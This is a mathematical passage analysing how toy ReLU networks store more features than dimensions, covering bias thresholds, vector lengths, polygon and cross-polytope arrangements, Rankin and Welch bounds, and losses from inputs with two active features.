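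Power activations give steeper energies. For networks that raise each output to an odd power $r$, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner found that the part of the loss proportional to $p$ contains $a_{ij}^{2r}$ for every ordered pair, multiplied by the average of $x^{2r}$. The last row of the table is the case $r = 3$, and $r = 1$ is the linear network. As Chen, Hardin and Saff (2020) explain, others had already generalised the frame potential to arbitrary powers of the absolute overlap, a family that includes $a^{2r}$.

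A high power makes the repulsion short-ranged. An overlap of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the interference energy in the ReLU and linear models but only one millionth with a cubic activation, so networks with high-power activations gain a lot from storing many slightly overlapping features. As the power increases, the largest overlap dominates the sum more and more, until only it matters. Elhage and colleagues similarly contrast the linear model's interference, which is a sum of squared overlaps, with the coherence used in compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements), which is the largest absolute overlap.

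### What the Thomson comparison assumes

Elhage and colleagues called the one-active loss only "vaguely similar" to Thomson's problem. To get a generalised Thomson problem from it, they assumed that all features are equally important, that a fixed number have length 1 and the rest length 0, and that all biases are zero. They described the resulting task as packing points on a sphere with a "slightly unusual energy function". Later in the paper, after finding that trained networks arrange features in shapes that also solve Thomson's problem, they made the stronger claim that there is "a very real sense" in which the model solves a generalised version of it.

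The claim is correct under their assumptions, as the equation for $L$ above shows. Because the lengths are fixed, the first term is constant, and arrangements differ in loss only through the pair energy. Because the importances are equal, every pair has the same coefficient.

The assumption about lengths leaves out a choice that has no counterpart in Thomson's problem, where the number of electrons is fixed. A network can drop a feature, adding $p/3$ to the loss, or shorten its vector. Removing a vector can only lower the total pair energy, so to compare arrangements with different numbers of stored features, one has to add $p/3$ for each dropped feature, as in the pentagon calculation.

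Zero bias is the hardest assumption to defend, because training usually produces nonzero biases when some overlaps are positive. Ivanitskiy and colleagues review experiments by several groups with many more features than dimensions and few active features, and report that the learned biases are all close to the same small negative number. Such a bias changes the shape of the repulsion.

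## How biases and vector lengths change the repulsion

With a negative bias, a silent output $j$ whose overlap with the active feature is $a > 0$ becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax - \tau)$, where $x$ is the active value and $\tau = -b_j$ is the bias threshold. It stays at zero until $x$ reaches $\tau/a$, and since $x$ is at most 1, an overlap smaller than $\tau$ never produces any signal. For larger overlaps the average squared error is

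$$\int_{\tau/a}^{1}(ax-\tau)^2\,dx = \frac{(a-\tau)^3}{3a} = \frac{(a+b_j)^3}{3a}.$$

Chen and colleagues derive this term in their closed formula for the one-active loss. It equals the zero-bias error $a^2/3$ multiplied by $(1-\tau/a)^3$, so a threshold $\tau$ equal to half the overlap $a$ removes seven eighths of this error.

The pair as a whole adds

$$\frac{p}{3a}\Big[(a+b_i)^3 + (a+b_j)^3\Big]$$

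to the loss, where a bracket $(a+b)$ counts as zero if it is negative. The two features share one overlap but each has its own bias, so the interference can run in one direction only. If $a = 0.3$, $b_i = -0.4$ and $b_j = 0$, feature $i$ disturbs feature $j$ but not the reverse.

A threshold shortens the range of the repulsion. Two unit vectors with a threshold of $\tau = 0.1$ stop interacting at 84 degrees instead of 90. The energy also rises more gently at the edge of the range, as the cube of $a - \tau$ rather than the square of $a$, so its curvature does not jump there as it does at 90 degrees with zero bias.

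### What the bias costs the feature itself

The same threshold applies when the feature is active. Output $i$ is then $\mathrm{ReLU}(l x - \tau)$, where $l$ is the squared length of $W_i$. Values of $x$ below $\tau/l$ come out as zero, and all larger values come out lower by $\tau$. Integrating the squared error over both ranges gives the own-reconstruction cost

$$R(l,b) = \frac13\Big[(1-l)^2 - 3(1-l)\,b + 3b^2 + \frac{b^3}{l^2} + \frac{b^3}{l}\Big], \qquad -l \le b \le 0.$$

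At zero bias, the loss is $\tfrac13(1-l)^2$. If $b$ is below $-l$, the output is zero for every input and the loss is $\tfrac13$, the same as for a dropped feature. The loss then doesn't depend on $l$ or $b$, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent can't revive the feature.

For a vector of length 1, the error that a threshold adds to the vector's own feature simplifies to $\tau^2 - \tfrac23\tau^3$, which is about $\tau^2$ when $\tau$ is small. The threshold also lowers the interference from each neighbour with positive overlap $a$ by about $a\tau$. Because $a\tau$ exceeds $\tau^2$ when $\tau$ is small, a small enough negative bias reduces the loss whenever a unit vector has any positive overlap. Zero bias is best for a unit vector only if every other vector is at least 90 degrees away.

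A longer vector repairs part of the damage. If one ignores the small range of values that come out as zero, the error of the active feature is $(l-1)x - \tau$, with average square

$$\frac{(l-1)^2}{3} - (l-1)\tau + \tau^2 .$$

This loss is smallest at $l = 1 + \tfrac32\tau$, where it equals $\tau^2/4$, so lengthening the vector removes three quarters of it. The rest remains because the output line starts too low and rises too steeply, which makes small values come out too small and values near 1 come out too large.

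But a longer vector also has larger overlaps with its neighbours, which makes interference harder for the threshold to remove. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that multiplying the weights by $\sqrt\alpha$ and the biases by $\alpha$ multiplies every output by $\alpha$, so the same outputs stay non-zero. For features with equal lengths and biases, the ratio $\tau/l$ alone therefore determines which signals produce a non-zero output. This ratio is both the cosine of the angle beyond which neighbours stop interfering and the smallest active value that still produces an output, so no choice of length can improve one without worsening the other. At a fixed ratio, length only sets the scale of the non-zero outputs.

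Elhage and colleagues noticed that the vectors of their trained pentagons were longer than 1 and attributed the extra length to this compensation. Their rule, $\|W_i\| = 1/(1-b_i)$, gives a length below 1 when $b_i$ is negative, so $b_i$ must stand for the size of the bias. Even then the rule is rough. For the best pentagon, whose bias is $-0.282$, it gives a length of 1.39 instead of the correct 1.17.

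### Positive biases

With a positive bias, the output for an inactive feature is non-zero even when no other feature overlaps with it. The interference term becomes $\tfrac13(a^2 + 3ab + 3b^2)$ if the overlap $a \ge -b$, and $b^3/(3|a|)$ if $a < -b$. Negative overlaps now add to the loss, and an orthogonal neighbour adds $b^2$. The loss from reconstructing the active feature itself is $\tfrac13[(1-l)^2 - 3(1-l)b + 3b^2]$.

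On sparse data, as before, a positive bias larger than order $p$ adds too much loss on the empty inputs. Positive biases are therefore useful mainly for dropped features, as in the network without superposition that *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses. The calculations below ignore this small gain and assign each dropped feature a loss of $p/3$.

### Six features in two dimensions

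The tradeoff between thresholds and vector lengths can change which arrangement is best. For example, six equally important features in two hidden dimensions can form a regular hexagon, a regular pentagon with one feature dropped, or a square with two dropped. At unit length and zero bias, the hexagon and the pentagon have positive overlaps only between neighbouring vectors, and the square has none.

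In units of $p/3$, a dropped feature adds 1 to the loss. Each feature in the pentagon has two neighbours with overlap $\cos 72° = 0.309$, which add $2 \times 0.309^2 = 0.191$. Five such features and one dropped feature have a total loss of 1.955. The square has a loss of 2. Each feature in the hexagon has two neighbours with overlap 0.5, so the hexagon has a loss of $6 \times 2 \times 0.5^2 = 3$. Dividing these numbers by $3n = 18$ gives the loss that Chen and colleagues use.

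| Lengths and biases | Pentagon, one dropped | Square, two dropped | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit length, zero bias | 0.109 | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| Best length, zero bias | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Unit length, best bias | 0.079 | 0.111 | 0.070 |
| Best length and best bias | 0.0687 | 0.111 | 0.0482 |

The first three rows are calculated here from the formulas above. The pentagon and hexagon values in the last row come from Chen and colleagues, and substituting their lengths and biases into the formulas gives the same values.

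At zero bias, the pentagon has a slightly lower loss than the square, and the hexagon's loss is much higher. With the best lengths and biases, the hexagon has the lowest loss and the square the highest. Adjusting the bias alone also produces this order (third row), but adjusting the lengths alone does not (second row). Without a bias, the best squared length for the hexagon's features is $2/3$, which lowers the hexagon's loss to exactly that of the square. Once the bias can vary, the best length rises from below 1 to above 1.

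Chen and colleagues found the best values by setting the derivatives of the loss to zero and solving the resulting pair of polynomial equations numerically. Their paper lists lengths, and the table below also gives the squared lengths. The last two columns follow from the formulas above, and the costs agree with theirs.

| Arrangement | Length | Squared length $l$ | Bias $b$ | Active values below this give no output | Total cost of the stored features, in units of $p/3$ |
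|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 1.170 | 1.370 | −0.282 | 0.21 | 0.237 |
| Hexagon | 1.321 | 1.744 | −0.618 | 0.35 | 0.867 |
| Heptagon | 1.448 | 2.098 | −0.967 | 0.46 | 1.749 |
| Octagon | 1.550 | 2.404 | −1.291 | 0.54 | 2.773 |

Suppressing the interference in the hexagon greatly distorts the active feature's own output. A feature with value 0.3 gives an output of 0, and one with value 0.5 gives 0.25. A value of 0.83 is reproduced correctly, while a value of 1 gives 1.13. Some interference also remains. The overlap between neighbours is 0.872, which is more than the threshold of 0.618, so a neighbour still causes an error when its value exceeds 0.71.

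Most of the loss of the best hexagon therefore comes from error in reconstructing the active feature. Each feature contributes 0.107 through its own reconstruction and 0.037 through interference in its output. In the pentagon, these contributions are 0.034 and 0.013. Interference makes up only about a quarter of the stored features' loss at the optimum, compared with all of it at unit length and zero bias.

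Prieto and colleagues describe the usual solution as a negative bias that brings the average interference after the ReLU to about zero, with squared lengths kept near 1 to preserve the signal. The small polygons fit this description only loosely because the overlaps in two dimensions are large. The six squared lengths of the best hexagon add up to 10.5. Elhage and colleagues count stored features in their larger networks by adding up squared lengths, assuming that each stored feature has a length of about 1, so their method would overcount the hexagon's six features.

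Each further vector in the plane adds more loss than the last. Going from a square to a pentagon adds 0.237 to the loss from the stored features, and the next three steps add 0.630, 0.881 and 1.024. Dropping a feature adds a loss of 1, so dropping the eighth feature gives a lower loss than storing it. With eight features in two dimensions, the total loss is 2.749 for the heptagon with one feature dropped and 2.773 for the octagon. This comparison covers only regular polygons, and an irregular arrangement could have a lower loss.

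For polygons with more than eight sides, Chen and colleagues found solutions to their equations only when the number of sides was a multiple of 4, and they conjectured that no other such polygon is a critical point. But their equations assume that every positive overlap exceeds the threshold set by the bias. In a regular nine-sided polygon, the nearest neighbours are 40 degrees away and the next ones 80 degrees away. If only the nearest neighbours' overlap exceeds the threshold, the equations have a solution with length 1.62 and bias −1.54. The second neighbours' overlap is then 0.45, well below the threshold of 1.54, so the solution is consistent and the conjecture fails for nine sides. However, this polygon has a loss of 3.87, compared with 3.75 for the heptagon with two features dropped.

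Elhage and colleagues write that models "will not embed 6 independent features as a hexagon", which seems to conflict with the hexagon's low loss. The pair energy at zero bias would explain their remark, but the one-active loss with free biases predicts a hexagon. The loss at their activation probabilities also has terms of order $p^2$, and gradient descent may fail to reach the hexagon even where it has the lowest loss. Chen and colleagues found hexagons when they sampled networks from the Bayesian posterior of this model.

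Free biases also improve the prediction of when a pentagon collapses as one feature's activation probability $qp$ falls below the probability $p$ of the others. The earlier prediction was $q \approx 0.94$. With biases, the best pentagon from the table, kept regular, has a loss of $0.190 + 0.047q$ on the stored features, while two antipodal pairs with the rarer feature dropped have a loss of $q$. These losses are equal at $q \approx 0.20$, and letting the pentagon deform can only lower that value. In the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained at $p = 0.05$, the pentagon collapsed at $q \approx 0.4$. The one-active loss with free biases is therefore closer than the earlier prediction, but it predicts the collapse too late. Inputs with two active features, which are not negligible at $p = 0.05$, may explain part of the remaining gap.

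### Vectors that do not count

With a negative bias, a dropped feature can keep a non-zero vector. The vector has no effect on the one-active loss as long as its overlap with each stored vector is below both features' thresholds and its squared length is below its own feature's threshold. Chen and colleagues saw such vestigial vectors in their pentagons, and their informal guide limits the length to the square root of the smaller threshold. For the pentagon's threshold of 0.282 that would be 0.53, which is too high. A vector of length 0.5 in the same direction as a pentagon vector overlaps with it by 0.585, so it disturbs the stored feature's output whenever the dropped feature's value exceeds 0.48. Pentagon vectors have length 1.170, so the limit in that direction is $0.282/1.170 = 0.24$. A non-zero vector in a trained network therefore does not prove that the network stores the feature,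 so the bias has to be checked as well.

### The energy is no longer a sum over pairs

For given lengths and biases, the one-active loss is still a sum of one term for each feature and one for each pair of overlapping vectors. Training also chooses the biases, however, and a feature has only one bias with which to hide all its neighbours. That bias enters only its own output, so one can optimise the biases one at a time. For unit vectors the best threshold of feature $j$ satisfies

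$$2\tau(1-\tau) = \sum_{i:\,a_{ij}>\tau} \frac{(a_{ij}-\tau)^2}{a_{ij}} .$$

Every neighbour above the threshold appears in the sum, so the best bias depends on all of them at once.

Suppose feature $j$ has one neighbour 60 degrees away. Its best threshold is 0.146, which gives an output error of 0.146 in units of $p/3$, compared with 0.25 at zero bias. Adding a second neighbour 60 degrees away on the other side raises the best threshold to 0.211 and the error to 0.211, less than the 0.293 that a sum over pairs would give. The second neighbour adds less than half as much error as the first because the feature's bias already suppresses part of the second neighbour's signal.

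The same holds for any set of neighbours around a unit vector. If we find the best threshold for each of two groups separately and use the larger one for both, it suppresses at least as much interference from each group as that group's own threshold did, and the damage to the feature's own signal counts once instead of twice. The loss from both groups together is therefore at most the sum of their separate losses.

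A third vector also changes the force between the other two. For a fixed threshold, the interference in output $j$ changes with the overlap at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{(a-\tau)^2(2a+\tau)}{a^2}.$$

At $a = 0.5$ this is 1 with zero bias, 0.57 with the best threshold for one neighbour and 0.40 with the best threshold for two. Adding the second neighbour weakens the repulsion from the first, even though the first two vectors have not moved. This interaction between three vectors comes from the shared bias, not from the terms of order $p^2$, so it is present even in the one-active limit.

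Each feature has one length, which multiplies its overlaps with all its neighbours, so the best length also depends on all of those neighbours.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) starts from the same one-active loss, with a separate activation frequency for each feature, and reports that its best weights and biases could not be found in closed form. It predicts squared lengths close to 1 and small negative biases of the same size as the overlaps. For networks with many hidden dimensions, the formula for the best threshold supports this. If a unit vector has the same small overlap $a$ with each of its neighbours, the best threshold is about $0.38a$ for two neighbours, $0.64a$ for ten and $0.87a$ for a hundred. The best length then exceeds 1 by an amount of order $a$. In the hexagon, where the overlaps are large, the squared length is 1.74.

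The growth of the threshold with $N$ also limits the total loss. With a hundred neighbours, the loss in one output is about 2.5 per cent of its value at zero bias. Setting the threshold equal to the largest overlap $a$ removes all interference in the one-active limit. The remaining loss per active feature is at most $a^2$ at unit length, or about $a^2/4$ with the best length, however many neighbours there are. For a feature with many neighbours, the loss therefore depends mainly on its largest overlaps and much less on how many small ones it has, unlike a sum over pairs.

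A pair energy is still a fair approximation when all features have similar surroundings. The learned biases that Ivanitskiy and colleagues reviewed were nearly equal within each network. With a common threshold, we can compare small changes in the arrangement by summing the pair terms $(a-\tau)^3/(3a)$, but the threshold must be determined from the whole arrangement. The approximation fails when we compare arrangements with different numbers of neighbours, such as the pentagon and the hexagon.

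## Which arrangements have the lowest pair energy

With zero biases and unit vectors, the pair energy is zero exactly when all stored vectors are at least 90 degrees apart. If every feature can be stored this way, the network perfectly reconstructs any input with one active feature, and the loss has no term of order $p$.

Letting the biases and lengths vary adds no arrangements to this set. Perfect reconstruction requires $\mathrm{ReLU}(l_i x + b_i) = x$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1, which forces $l_i = 1$ and $b_i = 0$, and the overlaps must then be zero or negative. The zero-bias assumption therefore starts to matter only when the features cannot all be at least 90 degrees apart.

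### At most 2m vectors fit

In one dimension two vectors fit, one positive and one negative. In 1955 the mathematician Rankin, in *The Closest Packing of Spherical Caps in n Dimensions*, proved by induction that the limit in $m$ dimensions is $2m$. Suppose that the non-zero vectors $v_0, v_1, \dots, v_N$ have no positive overlaps, and scale $v_0$ to length 1. Split each of the others into a part along $v_0$ and a part at right angles to it, $v_i = -c_i v_0 + u_i$ with $c_i \ge 0$. Then

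$$u_i \cdot u_j = v_i \cdot v_j - c_i c_j \le 0 .$$

The vectors $u_i$ lie in $m-1$ dimensions and again have no positive overlaps. At most one of them is zero, because two vectors opposite to $v_0$ would have a positive overlap with each other. By the induction hypothesis, at most $2(m-1)$ are non-zero, and adding $v_0$ and its possible opposite gives at most $2m$ vectors. The argument doesn't use the vectors' lengths, so the bound holds for any non-zero vectors.

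Rankin also observed that $2m$ vectors fit in only one way. The count reaches $2m$ only if $-v_0$ is present, and any vector can take the role of $v_0$, so all the vectors come in antipodal pairs. Given one pair $v, -v$, every other vector must have no positive overlap with either, so it is orthogonal to both. The $m$ pairs are therefore at right angles to each other, and the vectors are the corners of a cross-polytope, which is a square in two dimensions and an octahedron in three.

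In $m$ dimensions, at most $m+1$ vectors can all be more than 90 degrees apart. They can form a regular simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three), in which every overlap is $-1/m$. With $m+2$ vectors, some overlap must be zero or positive. *A brief introduction to equi-chordal and equi-isoclinic tight fusion frames* (Fickus, Jasper and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof, which is slightly corrected here. Any $m+2$ vectors in $m$ dimensions satisfy at least two independent linear relations, so some relation has coefficients of both signs. Moving its negative terms to the other side gives a vector $v$ that is a positive combination of some of the vectors and also of others. The inner product of the two expressions is $\|v\|^2 \ge 0$, so the overlaps between the two sets cannot all be negative. The printed proof takes $v$ to be zero, which fails when all the vectors lie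 in one half of the space, but the argument does not need this assumption.

### Ties below the limit

Three features in two dimensions are the smallest case with a real choice of arrangement. The energy is zero whenever all three gaps are at least 90 degrees. This includes the equilateral triangle, with gaps of 120, 120 and 120 degrees, an antipodal pair with the third feature at right angles to it, with gaps of 180, 90 and 90, and everything between them, such as 140, 120 and 100. If only the first feature is active, with value 0.9, the triangle's outputs before the ReLU are $(0.9, -0.45, -0.45)$. The ReLU turns these into $(0.9, 0, 0)$, the same output as the antipodal pair gives.

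The energy is flat over this region, so gradient descent on the order-$p$ loss stops once it gets there. Three unit vectors in random directions start in the region with probability 1/16. If descent starts elsewhere and reaches zero energy, it stops at the edge of the region, with at least one gap of 90 degrees.

Larger cases have the same kind of freedom, and two theorems describe it. Alfakih (2019) proves both with elementary linear algebra in *On Theorems of Šiňajová, Rankin and Kuperberg Concerning Spherical Point Configurations*. The pattern of overlaps can be drawn as a graph, with a line between two features when their overlap is negative and no line when they are orthogonal. By Šiňajová's theorem, the smallest number of dimensions that can hold unit vectors with exactly this pattern is $n - k$, where $k$ is the number of connected groups with at least two members. Each such group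 reduces the number of dimensions needed by one, regardless of its size. There can be at most $n/2$ such groups, so $n$ features need at least $n/2$ dimensions, which is Rankin's bound again.

Kuperberg's theorem covers $n$ unit vectors that span $m$ dimensions, where $m+2 \le n \le 2m$. If none of their overlaps is positive, the space splits into $n-m$ orthogonal subspaces, and a subspace of dimension $d$ contains exactly $d+1$ of the vectors. Five features in three dimensions must therefore consist of an antipodal pair on one axis and three vectors in the perpendicular plane. As before, those three vectors can take any arrangement in the plane with gaps of at least 90 degrees. Equal gaps give a triangular bipyramid, and gaps of 180, 90 and 90 degrees give an octahedron with one corner missing. In the second arrangement, one vector is orthogonal to all the others, and Alfakih points out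 that it can be grouped with either antipodal pair.

Elhage and colleagues call a shape built from smaller shapes in orthogonal subspaces a tegum product, and they suggested that high-dimensional solutions may often take this form. Every zero-energy arrangement in the range of Kuperberg's theorem must take it.

The theorem does not fix the sizes or shapes of the groups. Up to rotation, $d+1$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions have $(d-1)(d+2)/2$ free parameters, which is zero for an antipodal pair, two for three vectors in a plane, and five for four vectors in space. With 45 features in 30 dimensions, the order-$p$ loss is zero both for fifteen triangles, which have 30 free parameters in total, and for fourteen antipodal pairs plus a group of 17 vectors in the remaining 16 dimensions, which have 135.

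The order-$p$ loss does not require orthogonal vectors, even when there are enough dimensions for every feature. The leading order determines the arrangement completely only at $n = 2m$, apart from the choice of which features share a dimension. For other $n$, the loss on inputs with two or more active features determines which of the tied arrangements is best. A different energy can also separate some of the ties. *Majorization and minimal energy on spheres* (2020) shows that, for a family of distance-based energies, the best arrangements of $m+2$ to $2m$ points kept at least 90 degrees apart consist of regular simplices in orthogonal subspaces.

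### Above the limit some overlap is positive

When a network stores more than $2m$ features, a lower bound on the largest overlap follows from the frame potential, the sum of all squared overlaps that governs the linear network. For $n$ unit vectors the eigenvalues of $W^TW$ add up to $n$, and at most $m$ of them differ from zero, so

$$\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2 = \sum_k \lambda_k^2 \ge \frac{n^2}{m}.$$

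Equality holds when all $m$ eigenvalues equal $n/m$. A set of vectors with this property is called a tight frame. Benedetto and Fickus introduced the frame potential and characterised its minimisers as tight frames.

Now let $\gamma$ be the largest overlap between two different unit vectors. For every such pair $(a_{ij}+1)(a_{ij}-\gamma) \le 0$, while each vector paired with itself contributes $2(1-\gamma)$. Summing over all pairs and using the bound above gives

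$$\gamma \ge \frac{n-2m}{m(n-2)} .$$

The right-hand side is positive when $n > 2m$, so this is another proof of Rankin's limit. The bound is not sharp. For five features in two dimensions it gives 0.167, but the largest overlap in a regular pentagon is 0.309.

The pentagon is nonetheless the lowest-energy arrangement of five unit vectors in a plane. Its energy is 0.955 in units of $p/3$, the loss from dropping one feature. A single pair 45 degrees apart or closer adds at least 1, so every gap in the best arrangement exceeds 45 degrees. Above 45 degrees, a pair's energy is a convex function of the gap, so the sum over the five gaps is smallest when all are equal.

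### Squeezing a feature in or dropping it

Any network can store $2m$ features as orthogonal antipodal pairs and drop the rest, for a loss of $n-2m$ in units of $p/3$. Storing more features reduces this loss only if the added interference is less than 1 per extra feature.

At zero bias, adding a vector to a cross-polytope cannot lower the loss unless the existing vectors move. Let the new vector have squared length $l$. On each axis, its positive overlap with one of the two existing vectors equals the absolute value of its coordinate, so the squared positive overlaps sum to $l$. Interference in both directions contributes $2l$ to the loss, and the new feature's reconstruction error contributes $(1-l)^2$. The total is $1 + l^2$ in every direction, which is smallest at $l = 0$.

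How much can rearranging gain? Write $A = W^TW$. The whole order-$p$ loss at zero bias, again in units of $p/3$ and with dropped features as zero vectors, is

$$C = n - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,A + \sum_{i,j}\max(a_{ij},0)^2 = n - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,A + \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}|a_{ij}| .$$

If the opposite of every vector is also in the arrangement, each positive overlap has a negative counterpart of the same size, and the last sum vanishes. What is left depends only on the eigenvalues:

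$$C = n - \sum_k \big(2\lambda_k - \tfrac12\lambda_k^2\big) \ge n - 2m ,$$

because each term in the sum is at most 2, its value at $\lambda_k = 2$. No arrangement made of antipodal pairs can therefore beat the cross-polytope with the remaining features dropped. Many can tie with it, since any such arrangement with all $m$ eigenvalues equal to 2 reaches the bound. This explains why the hexagon at its best zero-bias length had exactly the same loss as the square.

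To do better, an arrangement needs a negative last sum, which means that its squared negative overlaps add up to more than its squared positive ones, counting each vector's overlap with itself. The pentagon meets this condition, with sums of 6.55 and 5.95 at unit length. If all $n$ vectors in an arrangement have the same surroundings, let $K$ be the sum of each vector's squared positive overlaps with the others at unit length. The best squared length is then $1/(1+K)$ and the total loss is $nK/(1+K)$.

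A bias threshold $\tau$ changes the comparison. If $\gamma$ is the largest overlap at unit length, the threshold $\tau = \gamma l$ removes all interference, and the own-reconstruction cost from the previous section becomes $1 - (1-\gamma)^2(2+\gamma)\,l + (1-\gamma)^3 l^2$. At the best length this equals

$$\frac{\gamma^2(3+\gamma)}{4}$$

for each feature, which is below 1 whenever $\gamma < 1$. The table compares the three strategies, with all costs in units of $p/3$. The 16 vectors in five dimensions are the corners of a cube that have an even number of minus signs.

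| Arrangement | $n$ | $m$ | Positive overlaps of each vector at unit length | Store $2m$, drop the rest | Store all, zero bias, best length | Store all, threshold at the largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | two of 0.309 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 2 | two of 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.31 |
| Icosahedron | 12 | 3 | five of 0.447 | 6 | 6 | 2.07 |
| Half of a cube's corners | 16 | 5 | ten of 0.2 | 6 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
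| 27 points | 27 | 6 | sixteen of 0.25 | 15 | 13.5 | 1.37 |

At zero bias, storing all the features reduces the loss by between zero and a quarter compared with dropping some. With a threshold, it removes most of that loss. The last column is only an upper bound on the best loss, because a slightly smaller threshold that lets some interference through can do better, as it does for the pentagon (0.24) and the hexagon (0.87). A low average also doesn't guarantee that the next feature is worth storing, because adding a vector can bring all the others closer together, as the eighth feature does in two dimensions.

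### Largest overlaps and the Welch bound

Since thresholds make the largest overlap matter more than the sum of squares, it helps to know how small that overlap can be. The Welch bound sets a limit, which follows from the frame potential, because the largest squared overlap is at least the average one:

$$\max_{i\ne j} a_{ij}^2 \ge \frac{n-m}{m(n-1)} .$$

Fickus and colleagues state that equality holds exactly for equiangular tight frames, which are tight frames whose overlaps all have the same size.

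The Welch bound limits both positive and negative overlaps, but the ReLU model penalizes only positive ones, so the bound does not apply directly. The octahedron has no positive overlaps and still satisfies the bound because its antipodal pairs have overlap $-1$. For an arrangement of antipodal pairs, applying the bound to the $n/2$ lines through the pairs gives $\gamma^2 \ge (n-2m)/(m(n-2))$. The icosahedron, with six equiangular lines in three dimensions, attains this bound at $\gamma^2 = 1/5$.

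For arrangements in general, the bound derived earlier has the same right-hand side but $\gamma$ in place of $\gamma^2$, which makes it much weaker. Some arrangements without antipodal symmetry do achieve smaller positive overlaps than antipodal ones can. For example, the half-cube has 16 vectors in five dimensions with a largest positive overlap of 0.2, whereas 16 vectors in antipodal pairs would have at least 0.29.

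In high dimensions, many vectors can have small pairwise overlaps. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner use finite fields to construct $m^r$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, for any fixed power $r$ and large enough $m$, with every absolute overlap at most a constant times $1/\sqrt m$. Random directions would come within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log m}$ of this bound. With thresholds at the largest overlap, each of these $m^r$ features would add at most a constant times $1/m$ of the loss that a dropped feature adds. They use the construction in networks with power activations. They list a tight understanding of the order-$p$ loss of those networks as an open problem, and they think gradient descent is unlikely to find solutions as structured as theirs.

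### Thomson's problem and universal optimality

Thomson's problem gives limited help in finding the best arrangements, because its lowest-energy arrangements are not known for every number of points (Cohn, 2016, *Packing, coding, and ground states*). Some arrangements, however, are optimal for a whole class of energies at once. In *Universally optimal distribution of points on spheres*, Cohn and Kumar write the energy as a function $f$ of the squared distance between two points. They call $f$ completely monotonic if it is non-negative, decreasing and convex, with derivatives that keep alternating in sign at all higher orders. Inverse powers of the distance are examples. An arrangement is universally optimal if it has the lowest energy for every such $f$ among arrangements with the same number of points.

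Cohn's list of known cases includes the regular polygons, the simplex, the cross-polytope, the icosahedron and the last two arrangements in the table above. Such arrangements always maximise the smallest distance between points. *Packing, coding, and ground states* also describes a case where the best arrangement depends on the energy. For five points on an ordinary sphere, the candidates are a triangular bipyramid and a square pyramid whose base lies below the equator. The ReLU energy is zero for the bipyramid. For the pyramid it is positive unless the base lies exactly on the equator, because two neighbouring corners at depth $h$ below it have an overlap of $h^2$. With the base on the equator, the pyramid is the octahedron with one corner missing.

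Universal optimality does not cover the ReLU energy $\max(a,0)^2$. It concerns energies that are completely monotonic in the squared distance $2-2a$, which means that all their derivatives with respect to the overlap $a$ are non-negative. The first two derivatives of the ReLU energy are non-negative where they exist, but the second jumps at $a = 0$, so there is no ordinary third derivative there. Smoothing the energy near that point would not help. Cohn and Kumar note that if a derivative of a completely monotonic function vanishes at one point, it vanishes everywhere, so an energy that is flat beyond 90 degrees would have to be constant.

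For small numbers of vectors, evenly spread arrangements have the lowest energy. The simplex and the cross-polytope have zero energy, and the pentagon is the best arrangement of five unit vectors in a plane. With ten vectors in a plane, the regular decagon is not the best. At unit length and zero bias it has an energy of 15 in units of $p/3$, while two pentagons placed exactly on top of each other have 13.8. The stacked pentagons are also stable against small movements, because the four neighbours at 72 degrees hold each vector in place more strongly than the vector it coincides with pushes it away. A network would do better to keep one pentagon and drop the other five features, which gives a loss of 5.96 in the same units.

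## Inputs with two or more active features

Below the limit of $2m$ features, many arrangements have zero pair energy, and the loss on inputs with two active features determines which of them is best. Above the limit, the same inputs add terms to the loss that a sum over pairs leaves out. Elhage and colleagues left these terms "to the reader", noting only that several interferences can compound and that active features can receive interference too. The formulas and numbers below are therefore derived here from the model's definition and checked against the earlier exact losses where the two overlap.

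As before, the coefficient of $p^2$ for a pair $\{i,j\}$ is the error when both features are active, minus the error when only $i$ is active and the error when only $j$ is active. Unless stated otherwise, all stored vectors have length 1, all biases are zero and all importances are 1.

### The outputs of the two active features

Suppose features $i$ and $j$ have overlap $-s$, with $s$ between 0 and 1, and are active with values $x$ and $y$. Output $i$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - sy)$, which falls short of $x$ by the smaller of $x$ and $sy$. For a fixed $y$, write $z = sy$. The average squared error over $x$ is

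$$\int_0^z x^2\,dx + z^2(1-z) = z^2 - \tfrac23 z^3 ,$$

and averaging over $y$ turns this into $s^2/3 - s^3/6$. Output $j$ has the same error, so the pair costs

$$\frac{2s^2 - s^3}{3}.$$

Neither feature interferes with the other when it is active alone, so this is the two outputs' entire contribution to the coefficient of $p^2$. At $s = 1$ this contribution equals $1/3$, the value found earlier for the antipodal pair.

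*Emergent phases of superposition* does the same calculation for a network that stores $m$ features orthogonally and adds one more as the opposite of an existing vector. The added loss is the probability that both features in the pair are active, times an average like the one above. With values uniform on $[0,1]$, storing the extra feature removes $p/3 - p^2/4$ of loss and adds $p^2/3$, so it lowers the total loss whenever $p$ is below $4/7$. The paper concludes that a network without superposition is never optimal on sparse independent data.

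If the overlap is positive, of size $a$, output $i$ is too high by $ay$, the same error as when feature $i$ is silent. The pair energy already includes this error, so the two outputs add nothing at order $p^2$.

That changes when the vectors do not have length 1. Output $i$ then misses by $(1-l)x - ay$, and the cross term contributes $-(1-l)a/2$. This lowers the loss for vectors shorter than 1, because the neighbour's false signal makes up for the feature's weak output. The shared vector $[1/\sqrt2, 1/\sqrt2]$ has $l = a = 1/2$, which gives $-1/8$ for each output and $-1/4$ for the pair, in agreement with its exact loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$. For vectors longer than 1, the term raises the loss.

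### A silent feature with two active neighbours

A silent feature with positive overlaps $u$ and $v$ to the two active ones receives $ux + vy$, and its average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(ux+vy)^2\big] = \frac{u^2+v^2}{3} + \frac{uv}{2}.$$

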